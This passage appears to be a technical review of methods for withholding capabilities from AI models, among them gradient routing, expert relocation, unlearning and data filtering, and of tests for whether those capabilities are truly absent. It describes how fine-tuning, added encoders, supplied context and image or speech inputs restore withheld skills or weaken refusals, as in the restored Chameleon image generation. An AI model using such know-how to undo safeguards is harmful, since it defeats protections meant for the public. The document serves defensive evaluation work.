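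Roland and colleagues tested only six of the 16 profiles: the core alone, the core with each single module, and the core with all four. The other ten, which use two or three modules, probably work too, because turning on all four caused no problems. But a developer would have to check, for instance, that the virology and cybersecurity modules don't weaken each other when both are on.

The researchers also trained story models with up to 20 modules. The average ratio stayed at about 0.9 for topics whose module was on and rose no higher than 0.74 for topics whose module was off. Twenty modules allow more than a million profiles, too many to test individually.

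A developer has to choose the modules before training, and each module is as broad as the label on its training data. The virology module learned from virology papers in general, so turning it off withholds knowledge useful for making vaccines as well as weapons. Separating the two kinds of knowledge would require labels that distinguish them, and even that might not be enough, because much of the underlying biology is the same. Roland and colleagues acknowledge that no method may be able to separate capabilities that overlap so heavily.

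### Training with half the labels missing

In another test, the researchers removed the labels from half the training data. Filtering and LoRA had to treat unlabelled text as general text, so their core models trained on half the material they were supposed to exclude. GRAM activated and trained every part on unlabelled text.

With all the modules off, GRAM's average compute ratio on the withheld subjects was 0.60, compared with 0.85 for both filtering and LoRA. On general text, its ratio was 0.96, slightly below filtering's 0.99. GRAM learned from the same unlabelled papers but stored less of what it learned in the core, as expected from absorption. Shilov and colleagues found more direct signs of absorption in smaller models, where unlabelled examples of the unwanted subject mainly changed the reserved parameters.

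This is GRAM's most important advantage over filtering, because real labels are never complete. But the test used 400-million-parameter models, and the researchers had to shrink each module from about 10% to 1.25% of the size of an ordinary feed-forward block. They also removed labels regardless of content. A real classifier is more likely to miss unusual documents, which may have less in common with the labelled ones and so be harder for a module to absorb. The Wikipedia experiment is somewhat reassuring because its labels came from a real classifier.

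### Does the separation hold in larger models?

Roland and colleagues trained models from 50 million to five billion parameters and increased the data in proportion. For GRAM, LoRA and filtering, the compute ratio on withheld subjects fell as the models grew. The researchers suggest that small models mostly learn general language from every subject, while larger ones learn more specialised facts that they can't get from the core data. If so, withholding a subject affects a larger model more.

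The result at five billion parameters is less reliable than the others. Only one model per method was trained at each of the two largest sizes, and GRAM did unexpectedly well on virology with the module on. The researchers drew a dotted line on their graph to show what they thought the correct value would be.

They trace the anomaly to a change in how they combined small batches before each update. The old procedure weakened the modules, so they compensated by training GRAM on three or four times as much text about the subjects. At five billion parameters, they switched to a better procedure but kept the extra text. In 200-million-parameter models, the new procedure alone raised the ratio on the kept subject from 0.75 to 1.11 and barely changed the ratio on withheld subjects. This result makes their explanation plausible, but they ran each method only once and have not repeated the five-billion-parameter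 run with corrected settings.

The researchers also measured only how well the models predicted text such as virology papers, not whether they could answer questions or plan an experiment. They did not study instruction tuning, which might weaken the separation. Their largest model was about 200 times smaller than the language model inside Kimi K2.5, so relying on GRAM without further tests would be a considerable risk for a commercial developer.

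### Moving knowledge out of a finished model

GRAM requires training from scratch, so it is little help to a developer who already has a model. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (Jin, Ma and colleagues, 2026) proposes REX, a method for mixture-of-experts models that have already been trained. REX moves knowledge of a subject into new experts and then deletes those experts.

It begins by counting how often the router chooses each expert for text on the subject and for general text. For expert i, the difference is

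Δ(i) = f(i, subject) − f(i, general)

In each layer, REX copies the eight experts with the largest differences. An expert that the router often uses for everything has a small difference, so REX leaves it unchanged. REX also multiplies the originals of the copied experts by a factor between 0.3 and 0.7, depending on the model, to weaken the knowledge stored in them.

Training then continues on both kinds of text. Text on the subject updates only the copied experts. General text updates only the original experts, and the copies are switched off while it passes through the model. The attention layers and other shared parameters stay frozen. Because the original experts are no longer trained on the subject, they gradually lose some of their knowledge of it.

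In four of the six experiments, the copies did not train and kept what they had inherited. Training changed only the original experts and the router, so "relocating" knowledge mostly meant making the original experts forget it.

The router also has to learn to use the copies. If z is the share of the routing weight that goes to them, training on Alibaba's Qwen3.5 added penalties proportional to

max(0, 0.75 − z) for text on the subject

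max(0, z − 0.02) for general text

Another penalty keeps the router from selecting the copies for general text. After this training, the copies received 65–76% of the routing weight for biology text, up from 17–27%.

Deleting the copies still leaves some of the knowledge behind, so REX finishes with a light version of RMU. If φ is the model's internal vector for a token, this step minimises

‖φ − c·u‖² for text on the subject, plus α‖φ − φ(before)‖² for general text

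The first term pushes vectors for the unwanted subject towards a random direction u, with c setting the length. The second term keeps other vectors close to their original values, and α sets the weight of this term.

### What REX removed

Jin and colleagues tested the models on WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of hazardous biology on which guessing would score 25%. Qwen3.5 scored 80.8% with the copies attached and 32.4% without them, a fall of 48.4 points. Its score on MMLU, a test of general academic knowledge, fell by only 2.9 points.

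Those figures compare REX's own model with and without the copies. The version without the copies scored 5.2 points lower on MMLU than the original Qwen3.5. Most of that loss was in biology and health, where the average fell from 86.9% to 66.9%. In all other subjects, it fell from 81.7% to 79.0%. The 5.2-point drop therefore understates the loss for medical students and others with good reasons to ask about biology.

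Jin and colleagues also fine-tuned the models on 250 million tokens of ordinary instructions that excluded life science. RMU, the best of nine unlearning methods on this test, had reduced the original Qwen3.5's score to 44.1%, but fine-tuning raised it to 78.3%. The REX model's score rose only from 32.4% to 42.8%.

However, the REX figure depends on the order of the steps. The researchers reattached the copies, fine-tuned the whole model and deleted the copies again. In a separate test, they fine-tuned the model without reattaching the copies. The table shows scores on WMDP-Bio and its cybersecurity counterpart, WMDP-Cyber:

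| Model and subject | Original | Copies deleted | Copies deleted, then RMU | Fine-tuned with copies, then deleted | Fine-tuned without copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, biology | 83.2% | 62.9% | 32.4% | 42.8% | 63.0% |
| Intern-S2, biology | 83.4% | 64.3% | 29.6% | 55.0% | 64.6% |
| Gemma 4, biology | 78.9% | 70.2% | 33.6% | 41.3% | 55.7% |
| Qwen3.5, cybersecurity | 57.6% | 43.2% | 28.2% | 27.3% | 35.9% |
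| Intern-S2, cybersecurity | 58.9% | 45.1% | 26.3% | 29.8% | 35.9% |
| Gemma 4, cybersecurity | 50.8% | 48.1% | 29.4% | 34.0% | 35.7% |

Deleting the copies lowered Intern-S2's biology score, while deleting the same number of randomly chosen original experts hardly changed it. But deletion alone left Qwen3.5 at 62.9%, far above chance, so most of the further fall to 32.4% came from RMU. When the researchers fine-tuned Qwen3.5 without the copies, its score returned to 63.0%, almost the same as after deletion alone. The same happened with Intern-S2. In both cases, fine-tuning seems to have undone the RMU step and left only the effect of deletion.

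Jin and colleagues conclude that the copies store the hazardous knowledge, because reattaching them brings Qwen3.5's score back to 80.8%. But the model scores 62.9% without the copies before the RMU step, so it must hold much of the knowledge elsewhere. Reattaching the copies may also let biology text bypass the experts that RMU disrupted, which would let the model use knowledge in its other layers again. That would explain why removing the copies lowers the score by 18.9 points before the RMU step and 48.4 points after it, even though that step doesn't change the copies.

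REX is therefore more useful to a developer who keeps control of the model than to one who releases its weights. The developer can fine-tune with the copies attached and delete them afterward. A customer who receives the public version has no copies to attach, so the last column is probably a better guide to what the customer's own fine-tuning would restore. Jin and colleagues did not fine-tune the final public version again or test deliberately retraining it on biology. Even so, 63.0% is well below the RMU model's 78.3%, so REX removed something that unlearning alone did not.

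REX can also reduce the model's performance for approved users. Intern-S2 with its copies attached scored 61.9% on biology before fine-tuning and 78.6% after, compared with 83.4% for the original.

### Isolating visual and audio skills

Shilov's, Roland's and Jin's teams all tested their methods on text. Jin and colleagues used Qwen3.5, which Alibaba describes as a step towards "native multimodal agents", but they trained its router to recognise hazardous subjects only in text. The router might not send a photographed page from a virology textbook to the same experts as the same page in text. If a developer later fine-tuned the model on such photographs, the parameters that remain after deletion could learn from them.

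Cloud and colleagues applied gradient routing to images on a small scale. They trained a network to compress images of handwritten digits into 32 numbers and reconstruct them. They routed learning about the digits 0 to 4 to the first half of the numbers and learning about 5 to 9 to the second half. To check the separation, they trained another network to reconstruct every digit from the second half alone. Its average error on 0 to 4 was nearly four times its error on 5 to 9, and its reconstructions of the lower digits all looked much the same.

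This worked only with a strong penalty that pushed the 32 numbers towards zero. Without it, a network trained on only half the digits still captured enough detail to reconstruct the others, presumably because all digits consist of similar strokes. With a strong enough penalty, training a separate network on each half of the digits gave a similar separation without gradient routing. The researchers also split the representations of a network that classified small colour photographs.

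Gradient routing can separate behaviours as well as subjects. Cloud and colleagues trained a simple agent to walk to two kinds of square on a grid, with a separate expert for each. They could then steer it towards one kind, even when only 1% of its training attempts were labelled with the kind it had reached.

A builder could try the same approach with the workplace assistant's tasks, training an emotion module on recordings labelled with the speaker's mood and the core on recordings with transcripts. Deleting the module might remove the assistant's ability to name emotions. But the core would still learn from the sound of people's voices, and the encoders that Zhou's and Koduru's teams probed kept a good deal of information about speaker and tone. Such information could remain in the core because, like the strokes in the digits, it is useful for several tasks.

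A customer with the weights could then train a small classifier on what remains, so a removable emotion module wouldn't solve the problem by itself. The builder would probably also need something like the penalty in the digit experiment, to discourage the core from keeping information that transcription doesn't need. That penalty could make transcription worse.

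## Testing whether a withheld capability is absent

A system may have a capability that it doesn't display, so builders need to test for a withheld capability however they withheld it. For the workplace assistant, the tests must cover speaker identification, emotion inference and voice copying. A sensible plan starts with the test that needs the fewest resources and ends with a test of the whole system. In this table, a system fails a test if it shows the withheld capability.

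| Test | What a failure shows | What a pass leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the system to use the skill | Users can already get at the skill | The system may be refusing, or may respond to a different request |
| Probe what crosses each boundary between parts | Later parts receive the information, whether or not they use it | A better probe might find more |
| Fine-tune with a fixed budget, then measure again | Anyone with the weights and that budget can obtain the skill | A larger budget or a better method might succeed |
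| Repeat the tests on the assembled system, with its tools and documents | Parts that passed separately produce the skill together | Customers may add parts of their own |

### Measuring the skill directly

To test for speaker identification, the builder could play the assistant labelled recordings of several people and ask which of them is speaking in a new recording. The builder should count refusals separately from wrong answers, because otherwise a system that always refuses would look the same as one that can't tell voices apart. Testing a copy without refusal training, if one exists, also helps.

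Voice copying needs a different measure. The builder plays the assistant a voice sample, asks for a reply in the same voice, and uses a speaker-recognition network to turn both recordings into vectors. The cosine similarity of the vectors measures how alike the voices are. Alibaba uses this measure to advertise voice cloning, and the Qwen Team's *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* (2026) gives a score of 0.833 in English for the larger of two models. A builder who is withholding voice copying wants a score that is low compared with a baseline, such as the similarity between the sample and the assistant's usual voice.

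Test scores can overstate what a model knows. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found in *Deep Ignorance* that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on WMDP-Bio, the biology test used on REX, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. They therefore dropped the questions that three other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868. They also used a harder format that scores each possible answer separately, so the model can't compare the options.

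Models can answer questions about pictures without seeing them. In *Learning to See Before Seeing*, Han, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained two models on questions about images without showing them the images, then trained them again in the normal way. The extra stage raised the models' average scores on image tests from 37.3% to 38.2% and from 38.6% to 39.6%, but the models became worse at reading text and charts. The gain came mostly from questions that general knowledge can help answer.

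The assistant's tests need a similar control. The builder could have a synthetic voice read out each speaker's words, then ask the assistant who is speaking. If the assistant does as well as it did with the real recordings, it is recognising people from what they say, which the requirement allows. If it does much better with the real recordings, it is using the sound of the voice.

### A probe for speaker identity

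A probe can detect information about the speaker that the assistant never mentions. Suppose 20 volunteers each record a set of sentences. The builder runs the recordings through the audio encoder and connector, and trains a classifier to identify the speaker from the vectors that reach the backbone. The builder tests the classifier on 400 new clips, 20 from each volunteer. The volunteers should all read the same sentences, so that the classifier can't use the words to identify the speaker, and they should record the test clips on another day in another room.

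If the vectors contain nothing about the speaker, the probe will be right 5% of the time on average. The standard error of that figure is

√(0.05 × 0.95 / 400) ≈ 0.011

A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or about two percentage points, either way, from roughly 3% to 7%. A probe performing at chance will therefore usually name between 12 and 28 of the 400 speakers correctly.

Many encoders will fail the test by a wide margin. If the builder's probe matched the 92% accuracy that Zhou's probe reached on Whisper, it would identify the speaker in 368 of the 400 clips.

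Results near 5% are harder to interpret. If the probe's true accuracy were 8%, it would get more than 28 clips right in about three tests out of four. If its true accuracy were 6%, it would get more than 28 right in only about one test in six, so the builder would usually miss the leak. Narrowing the interval to half a percentage point either way would take about 7,300 clips. The calculation assumes that the clips are independent. If the 20 clips from each session are so similar that all 400 provide only as much information as 100 independent ones, the interval widens to about four percentage points either way.

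A small leak can matter because the assistant receives many clips of each person. Suppose the probe is right 8% of the time and its mistakes are independent and spread evenly over the other 19 people. Over 500 clips, it would pick the true speaker about 40 times and each of the others about 24 times. An hour of meetings could therefore be enough to identify someone even if a single sentence is not. The builder should repeat the test with all of a speaker's clips from one meeting combined.

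The builder can run the same probe at several boundaries. In the pipeline design, the probe would read transcripts. In the design with an encoder, it could read the encoder's output, the connector's output and the backbone's layers. By the data processing inequality, information about the voice that is missing at one boundary can't reappear at a later one unless it arrives by another route. If a simple classifier doesn't find the information, the builder should also try a larger one before relying on that result.

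### Fine-tuning with a fixed budget

The next test is elicitation, an attempt to bring out a capability that seems absent. The builder fine-tunes a copy of the system on examples of the withheld skill and measures the skill again. Enough training can teach a suitable network almost anything, so the builder has to set a budget first. For the self-hosted assistant, the budget might be one engineer, one server, ten hours of labelled speech and a week of attempts.

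The result means little without a comparison. The builder should give the same training to a similar model that never had the skill, and calculate

r = (training the tested model needs) / (training the comparison model needs)

where both models have to reach the same score. A value near one suggests that the tested model is learning the skill from the beginning. A value near zero suggests that it had the skill all along. For Shilov's unlearned model, compared with the strictly filtered one, r is 13/92, or about 0.14.

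In one of the most demanding tests of this kind, O'Brien's team trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens after filtering out text related to biological threats. The stronger of two filters removed every document that contained at least two terms from a blocklist, about 8% of the pretraining documents. The other sent some of the flagged documents to a classifier and kept those classified as harmless. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training, and the researchers saw no loss of ability outside biology.

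O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on 305 million tokens of biology papers for 10,000 steps. Each of these fine-tuning attacks took about 17 hours on two H200 processors. They report that the filtered models resisted this training more than ten times as well as models protected only after pretraining. Earlier safeguards had generally failed within several hundred steps.

Circuit breaking, one of the methods they compared, trains small added matrices to scramble the model's internal vectors for harmful text. Before any fine-tuning, it protected about as well as filtering. But further training on ordinary Wikipedia articles quickly undid this protection, while the filtered models' scores on hazardous biology did not rise. A builder's test should therefore include harmless fine-tuning, since customers often adapt models to their own documents. Further training also restored some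 of what REX and GRAM had withheld.

These results support filtering as a way to withhold precise knowledge that appears in a small share of documents, but they offer less support for using it to control behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues cite experiments in which filtering out toxic text did not reliably make models more resistant to attack, and they suggest that a model needs no special facts to be toxic. Their own models handled only text, had no instruction training and were tested mostly on multiple-choice questions.

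The assistant's withheld skills don't fit the favourable case very well. Facts about a virus may appear in only a few thousand papers, but every recording of speech contains someone's voice. A builder can filter out labels that name the speaker or the mood, but can't filter out the sounds that distinguish one speaker or mood from another.

### When the prompt supplies what the model lacks

A model that hasn't learned a fact may still be able to use it if the prompt supplies it. O'Brien's team wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and asked them with and without the abstract. The filtered models did well when they had the abstract. Circuit breaking prevented this, and combining it with filtering gave the best protection overall. But no combination withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the abstract.

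The researchers note that someone who can find the right passage could simply read it, so the model adds less in such cases. The weakness can also be useful to a company that keeps its model's weights private. The company could filter hazardous knowledge out of the model, store it in a database, and connect the database only for approved users, such as vetted biologists, without a second training run.

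A labelled voice sample is the assistant's equivalent of an abstract. A system that has never learned any employee's voice could still identify employees if it can compare voices and a user uploads a labelled recording of each one. The builder therefore has to run the direct test both with and without samples in the prompt.

### Visual knowledge learned from text

A backbone can learn about a modality from text, so leaving out that modality may not remove every related capability. Han and colleagues describe earlier work in which language models that had never received an image wrote programs that drew complex scenes. Other researchers used the drawings to train vision models that then worked on real photographs.

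To find out where this knowledge comes from, Han's team trained language models on text alone and then connected each one to an image encoder. They kept the encoder and the later image training the same and varied the text. In one set of experiments, they trained three-billion-parameter models on 30 billion tokens each and changed the share of text that involved reasoning, such as code, mathematics and science. The average score on image tests rose steadily until reasoning made up about 75% of the text. Descriptions of how things look also helped, but a small amount was enough.

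The type of text mattered most for questions that require reasoning about a picture, such as working out how objects are arranged. More reasoning text improved these answers with all three image encoders tested. Two of them, DINOv2 and MAE, had learned from pictures without captions, so language learned by the encoder can't explain the pattern. The perception tasks, reading text in a picture and recognising what it shows, depended more on the encoder and on the examples used in the later image training.

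Han and colleagues worked with fairly weak models. Even a model trained entirely on code gave a sound explanation of its visual reasoning only 9.5% of the time, up from 4.5% with no code. The increase is still a problem for anyone who relies on omitting training data to withhold a capability, because filtering out the ability to reason about scenes would mean removing code and mathematics, which most products need.

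The same may be true of sound, although Han's team tested only images. A backbone trained on thousands of novels has been exposed to many descriptions of how angry people talk. If a customer attaches an audio encoder, the backbone may already associate a clipped, rising voice with anger.

### What it costs to add a missing encoder

Attaching an encoder takes very little compute compared with training a language model. Liu and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5 on about 1.2 million publicly available examples, and the 13-billion-parameter version took about a day on eight A100 processors.

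Han's largest experiment gives a more recent comparison. Training a seven-billion-parameter language model on a trillion tokens of text took 128 A100s about 32 days, or 98,000 processor-hours. The researchers then added vision with 2.5 million captioned images and seven million instruction examples, about five million of which included an image. If each image became 576 vectors, as in their smaller experiments, the total was

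7.5 million × 576 ≈ 4.3 billion image vectors

That is 0.4% of the text tokens. The examples also contained text, so adding vision probably took around 1% of the computation used to train the language model. Neither figure includes training the encoder, but anyone can download a trained encoder.

If customers have the weights, the builder's fine-tuning test should include attaching a standard encoder, because leaving the encoder out stops only people who lack a few hundred processor-hours. A commercial developer may use far more computation to get good results. NVIDIA, for example, used about 112 billion tokens in the two stages that added audio to Nemotron 3 Nano Omni. Someone who wants only to restore one withheld skill doesn't need that quality.

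### Chameleon's missing image output

In a jointly trained model, a developer may withhold an output without removing the ability behind it. Meta trained its Chameleon models to take in and produce any mixture of text and images with a single network. In June 2024, it released versions with 7 billion and 34 billion parameters for research, which accepted images but produced only text (Meta, 2024). Meta said that it had tuned the models for safety, that risks remained, and that it was not releasing the image generation model "at this time".

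The following month, Chern, Su and colleagues (2024) reported in *ANOLE* that they had restored image generation in the smaller model. They trained fewer than 40 million parameters on 5,859 images, which took about 30 minutes on eight A100s. This is about four GPU-hours, roughly a fiftieth of what LLaVA-1.5 needed to add image input.

The model is very unlikely to have learned to draw from so little data. *Thinking with Generated Images* (2025) says each image in this model takes 1,024 tokens, so the training set held only about six million image tokens. Most of the ability must have been in the released weights. Chern's team judged the results by looking at examples and reported no benchmark scores, so their paper doesn't show how much of the original quality returned. The quality was good enough that *Thinking with Generated Images* used Anole as the base for a system that draws pictures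 as part of its reasoning.

The restored ability also lacked the protection Meta had added. Chern and colleagues warn that they did not train Anole's image generation to be safe.

Meta had disconnected image generation but did not claim to have deleted it. A direct test would not have detected the ability, because the released model produced no pictures, but fine-tuning would have exposed it within an hour. A design that reserves parameters for image generation, such as LightFusion's, would have let Meta leave the ability out of the release entirely.

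### Skills that appear when parts combine

A system can also gain a skill that no one decided to include. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-Omni takes in text, images, audio and video and produces text and speech. Its developers report that it can also write working code from spoken instructions and video, which they call "Audio-Visual Vibe Coding". According to The Decoder's *Qwen3.5-Omni learned to write code from spoken instructions and video*, the Qwen team says it did not specifically train this skill. In a demonstration, the model built a snake game from a spoken description and a video clip.

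All the evidence comes from Alibaba. The *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* calls the skill emergent but includes no benchmark for it among its many results. Alibaba released the model only through its own service, so outsiders could not examine the weights.

The model's training makes its "emergent" ability to program from spoken requests less surprising. Alibaba started with a language model that could already program and connected it to a vision encoder and an audio encoder. After training everything together on about four trillion tokens, the developers found that the model still answered spoken questions less well than written ones. They then took questions that existed in both forms, had the model answer the written version, and trained it to give the same answer to the spoken one. After that, a model that programs well from written requests could be expected to do so from spoken requests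 too.

This kind of training is a particular concern for a builder with a capability profile because it carries over whatever the backbone can do in text, including abilities the builder meant to withhold from people who speak to the system. Testing the encoder and backbone separately would not reveal the combined skill.

Nobody can test every combination. Ten separate skills can combine in groups of two or more in

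2¹⁰ − 10 − 1 = 1,013 ways

It is more practical to start with each withheld capability and list what someone would need to reproduce it. For speaker identification, the builder should test the assistant with speaker labels, agendas, calendars and old minutes all connected, even if each component has passed its own tests. For emotion recognition, the builder should test it with the transcript, the timing of each word and any notes about sighs or laughter together.

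### Refusals after the parts are joined

If a builder withholds a capability by blocking it, joining parts can weaken the block. Developers usually use text to train a language model to refuse harmful requests. *Unraveling and Mitigating Safety Alignment Degradation of Vision-Language Models* (2024) reports that such a model often becomes less safe after someone adds a vision module. According to the paper, inputs with images produce internal vectors unlike those of the text used to train the refusals, so the refusals don't fully carry over.

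The proposed repair, cross-modality representation manipulation, adjusts these vectors while the model is running. It needs no further training, and the paper reports that it recovers much of the backbone's original safety with little effect on fluency. This suits a company that runs the model on its own servers, but customers who have the weights could leave the step out.

Alibaba's method of matching spoken answers to written ones might also help. If the written answer is a refusal, the training would teach the model to refuse the spoken request too. But the company describes the method as a way to improve answers and doesn't report its effect on refusals.

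A refusal also reveals little about what the model has perceived. *When Safety Overrides Vision* (2026) examined vision-language models as they refused to answer and found that the visual evidence could still be recovered from their internal vectors. Safety training had redirected the answer without removing the information. The vectors associated with refusing were clearly separate in some models but not in others, so a repair that adjusts them in one model may need changes to work in another.

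To check for weakened refusals, the builder can present each forbidden request in several forms, such as typed text, a photograph of the text and a recording. The useful cases are those in which the system refuses one form and answers the other. If b requests are refused only as text and c only as speech, the difference is unlikely to be chance when

(b − c)² / (b + c) > 3.84

With invented figures of 18 and 4, the result is 8.9, which would be good evidence that speech weakens the refusals. The builder should also run the same comparison on harmless requests, because a repair that makes the system refuse every spoken request would pass the first test.

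### Who a higher cost would stop

None of these tests can prove that a capability is absent, because a stronger attack might succeed. Defenders of filtering reply that a safeguard can still be worthwhile if it makes the capability hard enough to recover. O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps is not much training, and that anyone who can run 100 steps can probably run thousands. They expect good training data to be harder to get. The WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make, and O'Brien's team estimates that collecting suitable data for an attack might cost tens of thousands of dollars and require considerable expert help. They add that nobody yet knows how the effort spent on such data affects an attack's success.

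This argument is strongest for individuals and small groups who have the weights but lack specialist data. It is weaker for governments and large companies, which can pay for the data and the experts. People who can use the model only through an interface usually can't retrain it, so in their case it matters more whether the model keeps refusing and whether a prompt can supply the missing information.

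The training needed to restore a withheld capability also stops being a barrier to later users once someone shares the retrained model. Chern's team published Anole's weights, code and training data, so others could generate images without repeating even the half hour of training.

For the assistant, the argument is weakest against the customers who matter most. An employer that hosts its own copy may have years of recorded meetings, with names from the calendar and a separate microphone for each participant. These recordings are nearly ideal for training a system to recognise employees' voices, and they cost the employer almost nothing. The employer could also buy a separate speaker-recognition program instead. The builder can't prevent either, but it can measure how much the assistant would help. It can give an engineer a week with the assistant's encoder and a week with a freely available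 one, then compare the accuracy reached with each.
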